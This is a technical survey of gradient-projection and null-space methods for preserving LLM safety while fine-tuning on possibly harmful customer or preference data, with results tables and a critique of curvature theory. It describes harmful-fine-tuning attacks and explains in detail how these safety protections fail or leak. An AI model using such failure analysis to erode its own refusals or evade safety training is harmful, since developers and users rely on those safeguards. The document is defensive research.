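The rule comes from PCGrad, a method that Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* for training networks on several tasks at once, such as recognising images or controlling a robot. PCGrad projects each task's gradient away from the other's, since no task has priority. Adding two conflicting gradients still gives the right direction for lowering the summed loss, so Yu and colleagues expected conflict to be harmful only when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. They proved that, for two convex losses and small enough steps,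 PCGrad either reaches the minimum of the summed loss or stops where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

Methods that protect safety usually project only the user's gradient. *NeuronGuard* instead picks one of the two gradients at random to project whenever they conflict, so that neither the user's task nor safety always takes priority. The drawback is that the safety gradient loses its conflicting part about half the time.

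### How SafeGrad works

Yi and colleagues designed SafeGrad for companies that fine-tune a model on data uploaded by a customer. The company keeps a small trusted set of harmful prompts paired with safe responses, 100 of them in most of the experiments. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Compute the gradient of the customer's loss on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the safety gradient on a batch from the trusted set. The safety loss is the KL divergence from the original model, so the model must preserve all the original's output probabilities on these prompts, not just imitate one refusal.
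3. If the two gradients conflict, project the customer's gradient.
4. Add the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight $\rho$ that is normally 1, and update the model.

Because of the last part, SafeGrad avoids harm and also trains the model to behave like the original on the trusted prompts.

In the main experiment, the customer's data contained 1,000 examples. Most asked the model to classify the sentiment of a sentence, and between 5% and 25% were harmful requests with harmful answers. The table shows how often Gemma-3-4B gave harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts after fine-tuning.

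| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% | 25% | Average | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| Mixing in safety examples | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% | 22.84% | 94.22% |
| Safety prompt added after training | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% | 11.70% | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% | 4.02% | 93.71% |

The averages also include data that were 10% and 20% harmful. SafeGrad's protection hardly weakened as the share of harmful data grew, and it lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points. But when only 5% of the data were harmful, simply mixing in the 100 safety examples worked just as well. Ordinary preference data probably contain few harmful answers, so the 5% results are more relevant to personalization.

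The method also worked on other tasks and models. Averaged over the same range of harmful data, the rate of harmful answers was 3.86% for sorting news articles and 3.80% for school maths. On the sentiment task, it was 2.92% for Llama-3-8B and 5.78% for Qwen2.5-7B.

The method needed few trusted examples. When 10% of the data was harmful, the model gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with ten trusted examples and 3.5% with twenty, and using more than twenty brought no further improvement. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) offers a likely reason. It found that gradients from different refusal examples lie in a few shared directions, so one general refusal can stand in for many.

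The KL loss also provided much of the protection. When Yi and colleagues replaced it with ordinary imitation of refusals, the rate with ten trusted examples was 31.5%. With 100 examples and 20% harmful data, the rate was 11.7% with imitation and 4.4% with the KL loss. The KL version used nearly four times as much GPU memory and time as plain fine-tuning, and the imitation version used about twice as much.

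### Projection or just more weight on safety?

Substituting the projected gradient into SafeGrad's update gives

$$g_{\text{final}} = g_{\text{pref}} + (\rho + c)\, g_{\text{safe}}, \qquad c = \frac{-\,g_{\text{pref}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\|g_{\text{safe}}\|^2}$$

when the gradients conflict. SafeGrad's update is therefore a weighted sum of the original gradients, in which the weight on safety rises with the conflict. In the two-parameter example, $c$ is 0.5. With $\rho = 1$, the update is $(-0.5,-2.5)$, exactly what a developer would get by adding the two losses with a fixed weight of 1.5 on safety.

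*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) proves a similar result for PCGrad. It also compares PCGrad and several related methods with simply adding up the losses. None of these methods consistently beat the plain sum on image tasks or robot control when training included standard techniques to prevent overfitting and improve stability. Earlier studies had found PCGrad better at robot control, but its advantage disappeared when the plain sum was trained with the same techniques. On an image benchmark with 40 labels, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train as the plain sum.

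In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into two other languages, using a range of fixed weights for the two languages' losses. For French and Chinese, fixed weights could match every trade-off reached by the specialised methods they tried, including PCGrad. For French and Romanian, where Romanian had much less data, the best models came from fixed weights of about 0.7 and 0.3, and the specialised methods did worse.

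Xin and colleagues argue that many published gains came from poorly tuned baselines. In their experiments, the choice of which three learning rates to try changed the results six to seven times as much as repeating a run with a new random seed. Repeating runs with new seeds therefore can't rule out that a method did better because the baselines were poorly tuned.

The safety studies are open to this criticism. Yi and colleagues report a single learning rate, and *AsFT* (2025) found that mixing in safety examples works well only within a narrow range of learning rates. Mixing also gave safety much less weight than SafeGrad did. About one training example in eleven concerned safety (100 added to 1,000 others), whereas SafeGrad weights the safety batch and the customer's batch equally even before projection. At 20% harmful data, mixing led to harmful answers 32.7% of the time, compared with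 11.7% for SafeGrad with the same kind of refusal loss. That gap could come from the projection, the extra weight or both.

A fair comparison would keep SafeGrad's KL loss, drop the projection and try several fixed weights, but the published baselines don't include one. Yi and colleagues' other results suggest that a large fixed weight might not reduce accuracy much, since raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 with projection still in place lowered it only from 93.92% to 92.78%.

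Projection might still beat a fixed weight here, for two reasons. First, the KL loss has zero gradient at the start of training, when the model is identical to the original, and its gradient remains small while the model stays close, so a fixed weight has little effect. Projection removes the conflict however small the safety gradient is, because $c$ grows as that gradient shrinks. Second, the 2022 critiques studied tasks that were all worth learning, not data that might contain an attack.

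Projection could also be useful for personalization, even if it performs no better than the best fixed weight, because a company that personalizes a model for thousands of people can't search for the best weight for each one. A weight that suits a person who likes short answers may be too small for someone who dislikes refusals. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026), which studies preference training with several objectives, presents gradient methods as a way to avoid setting such weights by hand.

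### Averages that hide failures

SafeGrad protects the average loss over a batch of trusted examples, so the loss on some examples can rise while the loss on others falls. Suppose two safety examples have gradients $(3,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Their average is $(1,1)$, and an update of $(0.1,-0.1)$ is orthogonal to it. To first order, that update raises the first example's loss by 0.2 and lowers the second's by 0.2. The average safety loss stays the same, but the model may have stopped refusing the first request.

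Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, limit the number of such failures instead. If $\ell_i$ is the loss on safety example $i$ and $\theta_0$ are the original parameters, they require

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta_0) > \tau\big] \le \alpha$$

With the main settings, $\tau = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 5% of the safety examples may get worse by more than 0.1. Counting failures gives no usable gradient, so the method replaces the count with an upper bound that rises steadily as an example gets worse. Examples near or beyond the threshold then determine the direction of the correction.

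At each step, the method leaves the task update unchanged unless the update risks exceeding the limit, in which case it makes the smallest change needed to stay within the limit. This interferes less with the task update than SafeGrad, which projects whenever gradients conflict. Until it came close to the limit, a model could freely learn an unusual preference that slightly raises the loss on refusals.

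Entesari and Fazlyab report that their method consistently outperformed earlier defences on three models and three tasks when half of the training data was harmful. They took the settings for those defences from the original papers where possible, so the concern about tuning applies here too. The guarantee is only approximate in practice, because the method estimates the limit from small batches.

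### Protecting ability while safety is trained

Projection can also work in the opposite direction, by keeping safety training from damaging a model's knowledge and skills. Sun and colleagues' method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small sets of examples that represent abilities worth keeping, such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and removes from each safety update the component that lies in the span of those gradients. Unlike SafeGrad, OGPSA doesn't test whether the gradients conflict, so it removes this component even when keeping it would have helped.

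The table shows results after supervised safety training followed by DPO. Higher scores are better on every test. StrongReject measures safety, SimpleQA and MMLU measure knowledge, and IFEval measures whether a model follows precise instructions.

| Model | Training | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 44.8 | 3.3 | 64.3 | 73.5 |
| | Safety | 95.5 | 0.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 |
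| | Safety, general data mixed in | 73.2 | 3.5 | 56.9 | 70.9 |
| | Safety with OGPSA | 97.1 | 3.0 | 64.0 | 70.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 56.6 | 1.9 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| | Safety | 99.9 | 0.3 | 43.3 | 69.0 |
| | Safety, general data mixed in | 75.7 | 4.1 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
| | Safety with OGPSA | 94.5 | 3.3 | 57.7 | 70.0 |

OGPSA kept most of the safety gain on StrongReject. It also prevented nearly all of Qwen's loss in instruction following, and more than half of Llama's. Mixing in general data protected some abilities too, but made the models much less safe. Sun and colleagues report only one mixture, with 10,000 general examples added to 10,000 safety examples, and a smaller share of general data might have balanced safety and ability better. Their planned future work includes comparisons with stronger baselines that use the same amount of compute.

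The headline result is less informative than the individual scores. OGPSA raised the average gain over the original model from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen and from 19.74% to 32.98% for Llama. This figure averages the relative changes on ten tests, so a small change on a test with very low scores can have a large effect on it. Qwen's rise on SimpleQA from 0.5% to 3.0% accounts for 7.5 points of its 8.8-point improvement. For Llama, SimpleQA contributes more than the whole improvement because results on the other nine tests got slightly worse on average.

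OGPSA also has to recompute its reference gradients as the model changes. When Sun and colleagues computed them only once in a DPO run on Qwen, the SimpleQA score was 1.50%, no better than without protection. Recomputing them every five steps raised it to 3.35%.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect what each layer of the model computes, not the loss on reference examples. Their method, NSPO, starts by running 1,000 general prompts through the model and recording the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If a layer multiplies its input by weights $W$ and training adds an update $\Delta$ with $\Delta K = 0$, then

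$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on those prompts doesn't change. NSPO projects every update so that this approximately holds. For a simple case, suppose all general inputs are multiples of $(1,0)$. The update $(0, 0.5)$ leaves the output for each of them unchanged, but adds 0.5 to the output for a harmful prompt represented as $(1,1)$.

Niu and colleagues used NSPO in reinforcement learning with a safety reward. After training, the success rate of HarmBench attacks fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 7.5% to 0.2% on Llama-3-8B. Qwen's maths score on GSM8K went from 81.7% to 82.0%, and its MMLU score stayed at 71.7%. The largest loss of ability was about 3 points, on a test of general instructions. NSPO needed 11,000 safety examples, 40% of the dataset that the other methods used.

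Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty preserved the models' abilities but left them much less safe than training without the penalty did. NSPO, which drops the penalty, preserved their abilities and made them safe. This is better evidence for projection than the SafeGrad comparison, because the researchers ran the same algorithm with and without projection. But they used one standard penalty strength, and a weaker penalty might have narrowed the gap.

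NSPO also shows that protecting existing abilities limits what a model can learn. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general prompts from 500 to 2,000, the models kept more of their abilities but became less safe, because fewer directions remained for the safety updates. For the same reason, a model would probably learn less of the user's preferences if a developer protected refusals, honesty and knowledge during preference training.

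### Correcting a finished adapter

Some methods edit the adapter (the matrices that LoRA adds) after fine-tuning. The best known is SafeLoRA. As *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) explains, SafeLoRA treats the difference in weights between the safety-trained model and the same model before safety training as the safe direction. If a layer of the adapter is too dissimilar from its projection onto that direction, SafeLoRA replaces the layer with the projection.

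Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, shrink the part of the adapter that lies outside the safe directions, more strongly when that part is large. They tested several corrections on adapters trained on data that was 5% unsafe. The table shows attack success, with instruction-following scores in brackets.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7% (73.6) | 2.5% (76.5) |
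| Plain LoRA | 60.6% (83.0) | 48.9% (84.4) |
| SafeLoRA | 62.1% (80.9) | 4.0% (85.1) |
| CSULoRA | 1.7% (79.2) | 1.4% (85.8) |

SafeLoRA worked well on Gemma but not at all on Llama with the same threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used default settings for the rival methods, although they tried a second threshold for SafeLoRA, which barely changed the adapter. CSULoRA did well on both models, but the test counted refusal phrases and didn't assess the content of the answers.

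These corrections may work poorly for unusual preferences. The difference between a model before and after its developer trained it includes everything that training taught, such as the tone and length that most annotators liked. Keeping only changes along the directions of that difference could push an adapter trained on unusual preferences back towards the consensus, even when those preferences have nothing to do with safety.

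*RefusalGuard* defines what to protect more narrowly. It finds the directions in the model's internal states that are linked to refusal and penalises changes to those states along them during fine-tuning. The penalty would affect a preference about tone only if the model represents that preference along the same directions.

### What projection does to dissenting preferences

If a user consistently prefers answers that help with dangerous requests, projection removes most of that preference's gradient, so the model hardly learns it. The developer wants this, but it means projection can't both keep the model safe and give such users the model they asked for.

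For a user who likes short answers about cooking, the two gradients may be almost orthogonal. Projection would then leave the preference intact but do little to protect refusals. Safety can still collapse in such cases, as *When Safety Routing Breaks* found after fine-tuning on harmless examples chosen for low conflict. Any protection would have to come mainly from the safety gradient that SafeGrad adds at every step.

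The hardest case is a user who dislikes cautious wording but doesn't object to refusals. SafeGrad's KL loss preserves the original model's tone as well as its decision to refuse, so a blunter refusal would count as a loss of safety. If the model uses the same parameters for its tone elsewhere, projection could also keep it from becoming blunter in harmless answers. A developer could instead write refusals in several tones for the trusted set and train on those, but this requires an imitation loss, which gave weaker protection in Yi and colleagues' experiments.

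Honesty needs its own trusted examples, because refusal examples would probably not reveal that a model was learning to confirm a user's false beliefs. The honesty examples would have to include conversations in which the model politely disagrees with a user who is wrong. The OGPSA experiments support keeping such sets separate. Protecting helpfulness alone did little for factual accuracy, and combining the helpfulness and truthfulness examples into one gradient gave an IFEval score of 61.0%, compared with 63.4% when each had its own direction.

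If preferences further from the consensus also conflict more with safety, projection will remove more of what dissenters want. Everyone's model would then stay safe, but dissenters' models would match their preferences less well. An average over all users could hide this difference, so a test should report refusals and preference fit for each user. The eight users in PersonalLLM would be a reasonable start.

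Nobody seems to have run such a test. SafeGrad's user data came from classification and maths tasks mixed with harmful answers, and OGPSA and NSPO trained models on safety data. *MGDA-Decoupled* and *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) apply gradient methods to preference pairs, but each of their datasets represents an objective such as helpfulness rather than a person.

The nearest experiment is in online shopping. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to pick out and explain technical terms in product descriptions. Its method gives priority to basic objectives such as accuracy and completeness, and removes the part of the gradients for clicks and likes that overlaps with the gradients for those objectives. Completeness reached 94.1%, about 10.5 points more than with a standard reinforcement learning method.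 But the method also smoothed the rewards and capped the updates, so projection may not have caused the gain. The experiment pooled clicks and likes from many shoppers, and none of the protected objectives concerned safety.

Developers could also leave the preference training unchanged and check the answers afterwards. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which trains personalized reward models, suggests combining them with a shared safety model that filters or constrains unsafe outputs. Such a filter wouldn't depend on whether an unsafe answer came from gradient conflict, drift or a change of character. It would help less with honesty, because a dangerous recipe is easier to detect than a false statement that the user wanted to hear.

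## Why safety can erode despite projection

Gradient projection removes the harmful part of an update, using either the current safety gradient or directions computed before training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer et al., 2026) argues that this protection is temporary because the curvature of the new task's loss steers training back into the directions on which safety depends. The paper's theorem shows how curvature can do this in training without projection, but it doesn't show that projection fails. Projection would fail only if the sensitive directions moved during training or the developer had estimated them badly.

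### Curvature and the Fisher matrix

Curvature is how quickly the slope of a loss changes as the parameters move. Where curvature is high, the loss is like a narrow valley in which a small sideways step leads steeply uphill. The slope is zero on the valley floor, so the gradient there does not show how steep the sides are.

The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures this kind of curvature for a model's output probabilities. Let $v$ be the gradient of the log-probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ on a prompt $x$. The matrix is the average of $v$ times its own transpose, taken over prompts and the model's own answers:

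$$F = \mathbb{E}\big[v\,v^\top\big]$$

If training changes the parameters by a small amount $\delta$, the KL divergence from the starting model is about $\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$, where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Suppose a single parameter $z$ sets the probability of refusing, $p = \sigma(z)$. Its Fisher information is $p(1-p)$, or 0.09 for a model that refuses 90% of the time. Lowering $z$ by 0.5 reduces the refusal rate to 85%. The formula gives a divergence of 0.011, and the true value is 0.013.

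Springer and colleagues measure this divergence on examples of safe behaviour and use it as the safety loss. Batra, Karuturi and colleagues use the same formula in *The Geometry of Forgetting* to define a region of acceptable updates. The region is an ellipsoid, long in the directions where $F$ is small and short where $F$ is large.

Both theories matter most if a few directions hold most of the curvature, and measurements suggest that they do. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, the single sharpest direction in each part of the model held on average 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. If ten directions among 8 billion parameters were sensitive, a random update would put only about one part in 800 million of its squared length in them. Springer and colleagues argue that this is false reassurance about fine-tuning, because its updates aren't random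 and change direction during training.

### The fourth-power law

The theorem has three conditions. Safety must be sensitive to only a few directions, the first update must nearly avoid them, and the curvature of the task loss must turn later updates towards them. A model with two parameters, both starting at zero, meets all three:

$$L_{\text{task}} = -x - cxy, \qquad L_{\text{safe}} = \tfrac12 k y^2$$

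Only $y$ affects safety. The task gradient at the start is $(-1, 0)$, so the first step changes $x$ alone. But the slope of the task loss along $y$ is $-cx$, so once $x$ has grown, training begins to raise $y$ as well. Let $t$ be the learning rate times the number of steps. For very small steps,

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 1 + cy, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = cx$$

Early in training $x \approx t$, which gives $y \approx ct^2/2$ and therefore

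$$L_{\text{safe}} \approx \frac{k c^2 t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the safety loss by 16. Here are the exact values for $c = 0.1$ and $k = 100$:

| Time | $x$ | $y$ | Task loss | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | −1.01 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 2.01 | 0.20 | −2.05 | 2.01 |
| 4 | 4.11 | 0.81 | −4.44 | 32.9 |

If the first update already pointed partly along $y$, then $y$ would grow in proportion to $t$ and the safety loss in proportion to $t^2$. Measuring the safety loss at several points early in training could therefore distinguish ordinary gradient conflict from curvature. Springer and colleagues suggest that their law explains the sudden safety failures others have seen, but they don't measure the exponent in their experiments.

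The toy model also shows how fine-tuning on the preferences of either of two people with opposite tastes could make a model less safe, which first-order gradient conflict can't explain. Swapping the labels in DPO reverses the initial gradient, much like changing the task loss to $x + cxy$. Training then moves $x$ to about $-t$, but $y$ still rises to $ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is the same for both people.

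For mixed labels, the initial DPO push is proportional to $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the user's rate of agreement with the majority, and the drift along $y$ is proportional to the square of this push. The safety loss is then proportional to $(p - 0.5)^4$. If all pairs affect the parameters in the same way, a user with 0.93 agreement would cause about 41 times as much early damage as a user with 0.33. Real preference data are messier, but curvature gives no general reason to expect more harm from dissenters.

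### A gap in the proof

The proof of the fourth-power law subtracts an error that can grow as $t^3$. For small $t$, that is larger than the $t^4$ term it is supposed to leave behind. The toy model escapes the problem because its safety valley is straight. Suppose the valley curves instead:

$$L_{\text{safe}} = \tfrac12 k\,(y - ax^2)^2$$

The Fisher matrix at the start is unchanged and the three conditions still hold. But if $a = c/2$, training turns in the same direction as the valley and stays close to its floor. With the numbers above and $a = 0.05$, the safety loss at time 2 is 0.0002 instead of 2.01. The law must therefore also assume that the valley doesn't turn along with training. An appendix to the paper lets the sensitive directions rotate if the rotation is weak enough, but keeps the same error term.

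The theory's claims about defences have become more cautious. According to the original paper, current defences are fundamentally insufficient. A June 2026 abstract of the same theory still says that the three conditions guarantee degradation, but it says only that fixed, first-order protection can fail. A paper index lists this abstract under *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026), apparently by mistake.

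### What projection changes

In the straight valley, removing the $y$ component from every update keeps $y$ at exactly zero, however long training lasts and however curved the task loss is. The theorem doesn't apply, because training no longer follows the full task gradient. The curved valley is different. This table gives the safety loss at time 2 for both valleys:

| Valley | No projection | $y$ removed throughout | Direction recomputed once, at time 1 | Direction recomputed continuously |
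|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Curved | 0.0002 | 2.00 | 0.51 | 0 |

In the curved valley, a fixed projection stops the model from following the turn, which causes harm that ordinary training would have avoided. Recomputing the direction once removes about three quarters of that harm. Springer and colleagues accept that a projection could keep working if it continuously tracked the sensitive directions, so their objection applies mainly to fixed projections.

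SafeGrad recomputes its safety gradient at every step, so it can at least partly follow a turn. But its KL loss has zero gradient at the start, so it can't reveal a conflict there. In the straight valley with steps of 0.1, the first step changes only $x$. The second raises $y$ to 0.001, which produces the first nonzero safety gradient. Projection then holds $y$ at that value, where the safety loss is 0.00005. Missing the conflict at the start does little harm in this example, though it would do more with larger steps. In practice, the safety gradient also comes from a small batch of trusted examples, so it can miss a sensitive direction that those examples don't involve.

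### Do the sensitive directions move?

Some evidence suggests that safety-related directions shift during fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* tracked the directions linked to refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. During ordinary fine-tuning, their alignment with the original model's directions fell from 0.91 to 0.63, and the strength of the refusal signal along the original directions fell by about a third. But these directions are in the model's internal states, while the theory concerns directions in its parameters.

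*When Safety Routing Breaks* measured curvature in the parameters before and after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. In one component of the last layer, the sharpest direction for refusals became 11.2 times as sharp, while the one for science questions became only about 1.2 times as sharp. In the middle layers, the curvature for refusals fell. The geometry evidently changes, but a change in sharpness doesn't show that the directions rotated.

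The rise in sharpness could be a result of the lost refusals as well as a cause. The researchers computed it from gradients of the log-probability of refusing, which are close to zero when a model is almost certain to refuse. In the one-parameter example, the squared gradient is 0.0001 at a refusal probability of 99% and 0.25 at 50%. This may also be why safety training lowered the curvature about a hundredfold in most layers. The lower curvature seems to conflict with Springer and colleagues' claim that safety training leaves a model in a sharply curved and therefore brittle position.

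Other work suggests that the directions are more stable. Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues report in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* that fine-tuned models keep the shape of their loss landscape for harmful content, whichever fine-tuning method is used. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) proposes that the loss of safety follows one persistent direction, set early in a model's training history. If so, a developer might need to find the direction only once.

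Projection with a fixed set of directions could also fail even if the safety directions do not rotate. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* tested whether safety occupies its own directions in the weights and found that it does not. If safety and ordinary learning use the same directions, projection will either fail to protect safety or stop the model from learning the new task.

### The overlap score

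To test their theory, Springer and colleagues asked whether harmful fine-tuning moves the weights along sensitive directions more than harmless fine-tuning does. They computed a Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers, took the total weight change $\Delta W$ after fine-tuning, and compressed both with the same random projection $R$. The overlap score is

$$\text{OS} = (R\,\Delta W)^\top F\,(R\,\Delta W)$$

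which has the same form as the estimate of safety loss. They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and had a language model rate the harmfulness of their answers to 520 harmful requests, from 1 (harmless) to 5. This table gives the ratings, not the overlap scores:

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, full | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
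| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, random 100 | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen to harm safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

When the researchers trained all the parameters, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of the harmful answers, and the harmless datasets scored much lower. The chosen Alpaca examples did serious damage, but their score didn't clearly differ from those of harmless data. The researchers suggest that noise from the compression or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this. The score arguably also failed to reflect the damage from school maths, which scored low even though full fine-tuning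 on it left Qwen nearly as harmful as the financial advice did.

Under LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harm. Springer and colleagues suspect that LoRA introduces new dominant directions, which would make a Fisher matrix from the original model a poor guide. This seriously limits the score's use in personalization, where small adapters are a natural way to serve many users.

The score also grows with the square of the size of the weight change, so a dataset could score highly because it moved the model a long way, even if the direction wasn't dangerous. Comparing the score with the size of the weight change would help separate the effects of size and direction. Because the score requires the finished weight change, a developer can compute it before testing a model's safety but not before training.

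### Fixed and refreshed directions in practice

The most direct comparison of fixed and refreshed directions measures general ability. In *Towards Continual Learning*, Chavan, Sareen and colleagues (2026) block changes to each weight matrix in all but the 1% of directions in which it acts most weakly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on science, finance, pathology and medicine, and measured how much ability it retained on five tests of knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions.

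Recomputing the protected directions every ten steps helped the model learn the new tasks, but it lost about 3 to 5 more points of earlier ability than with fixed directions. This seems to contradict what the curved valley predicts because the two methods compute the refreshed directions differently. In the toy model, the refreshed direction always came from the original safety loss. Chavan and colleagues recompute theirs from the current weights, so each refresh partly protects a model that has already changed and stops protecting some directions that mattered to the original. Developers tracking refusals should therefore keep comparing them with the original model's behaviour.

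Refreshing did help Sun and colleagues protect factual knowledge, but they recomputed gradients on examples of the abilities they wanted to keep, which is closer to the refresh in the toy model.

Projection can fail for a more mundane reason too. Developers often project the gradient and then pass it to Adam, which rescales each parameter separately. A gradient of $(2, -1)$ is orthogonal to a protected direction $(1, 2)$. Adam's first step with size 0.1 turns it into an update of $(-0.1, 0.1)$, whose dot product with that direction is 0.1. Chavan and colleagues measured this leak by training Qwen2.5-0.5B for 60 steps on eight examples:

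| What they projected | Weight change in protected directions | Rise in loss on ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98% | 13.0 |
| The gradient, before Adam | 69% | 0.72 |
| The gradient and Adam's update | 0% | 3.28 |
| Adam's update only | 0% | 0.13 |

Projecting Adam's final update worked best. But the method in the third row also leaked nothing into the protected directions, and it did more damage than the method that leaked 69%. Keeping updates out of the protected directions is evidently not enough to preserve a model's behaviour, at least when those directions come from the weights alone.

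The effect of a projection also depends on where a developer applies it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a fixed set of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by comparing its internal states under prompts that described the speaker as reckless or cautious. Removing these directions from the internal states throughout fine-tuning lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing them from the weight gradients barely changed the rate (26.6% against 26.7%). But removing them from the internal states also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so a similar method might also prevent a model from learning a user's preferences.

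*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for protecting guard models, which screen requests for other AI systems. The method finds 32 directions per layer that separate harmful from harmless prompts and penalises changes to the model's internal states along them. The directions stay fixed, but the method updates the weight on each one every 50 steps and adjusts the strength of the whole penalty according to gradient conflict.

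Fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples cut Granite Guardian's refusal rate from 85% to zero without the penalty and to 75% with it, though these rates come from only 20 prompts. Without the penalty, the model gave only off-topic or incoherent answers, and its internal states no longer differed between harmful and harmless prompts. This looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of refusals.

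On four larger benchmarks, attack success against WildGuard, another guard model, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% after ordinary fine-tuning but was 3.6% with the penalty. But the penalty hardly changed how far WildGuard's states moved along the protected directions in the last layer (17.17 against 17.21), so reduced movement can't easily explain the improvement. Hossain and colleagues didn't compare fixed directions with refreshed ones. Their direction weights, though called "Fisher", are average squared activations, so the experiment doesn't test whether tracking curvature protects refusals.

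A developer may not need to track anything if a few examples can restore safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and fifty were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. The repair mostly left general ability intact, although one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test. Replacing the last layer's internal state with the one from before fine-tuning restored 96.9% of the model's original lean towards refusing, so most of what it needed to refuse had survived. The study didn't involve personal preferences, and training on a few stock refusals might also undo some of the tone a user had asked for.
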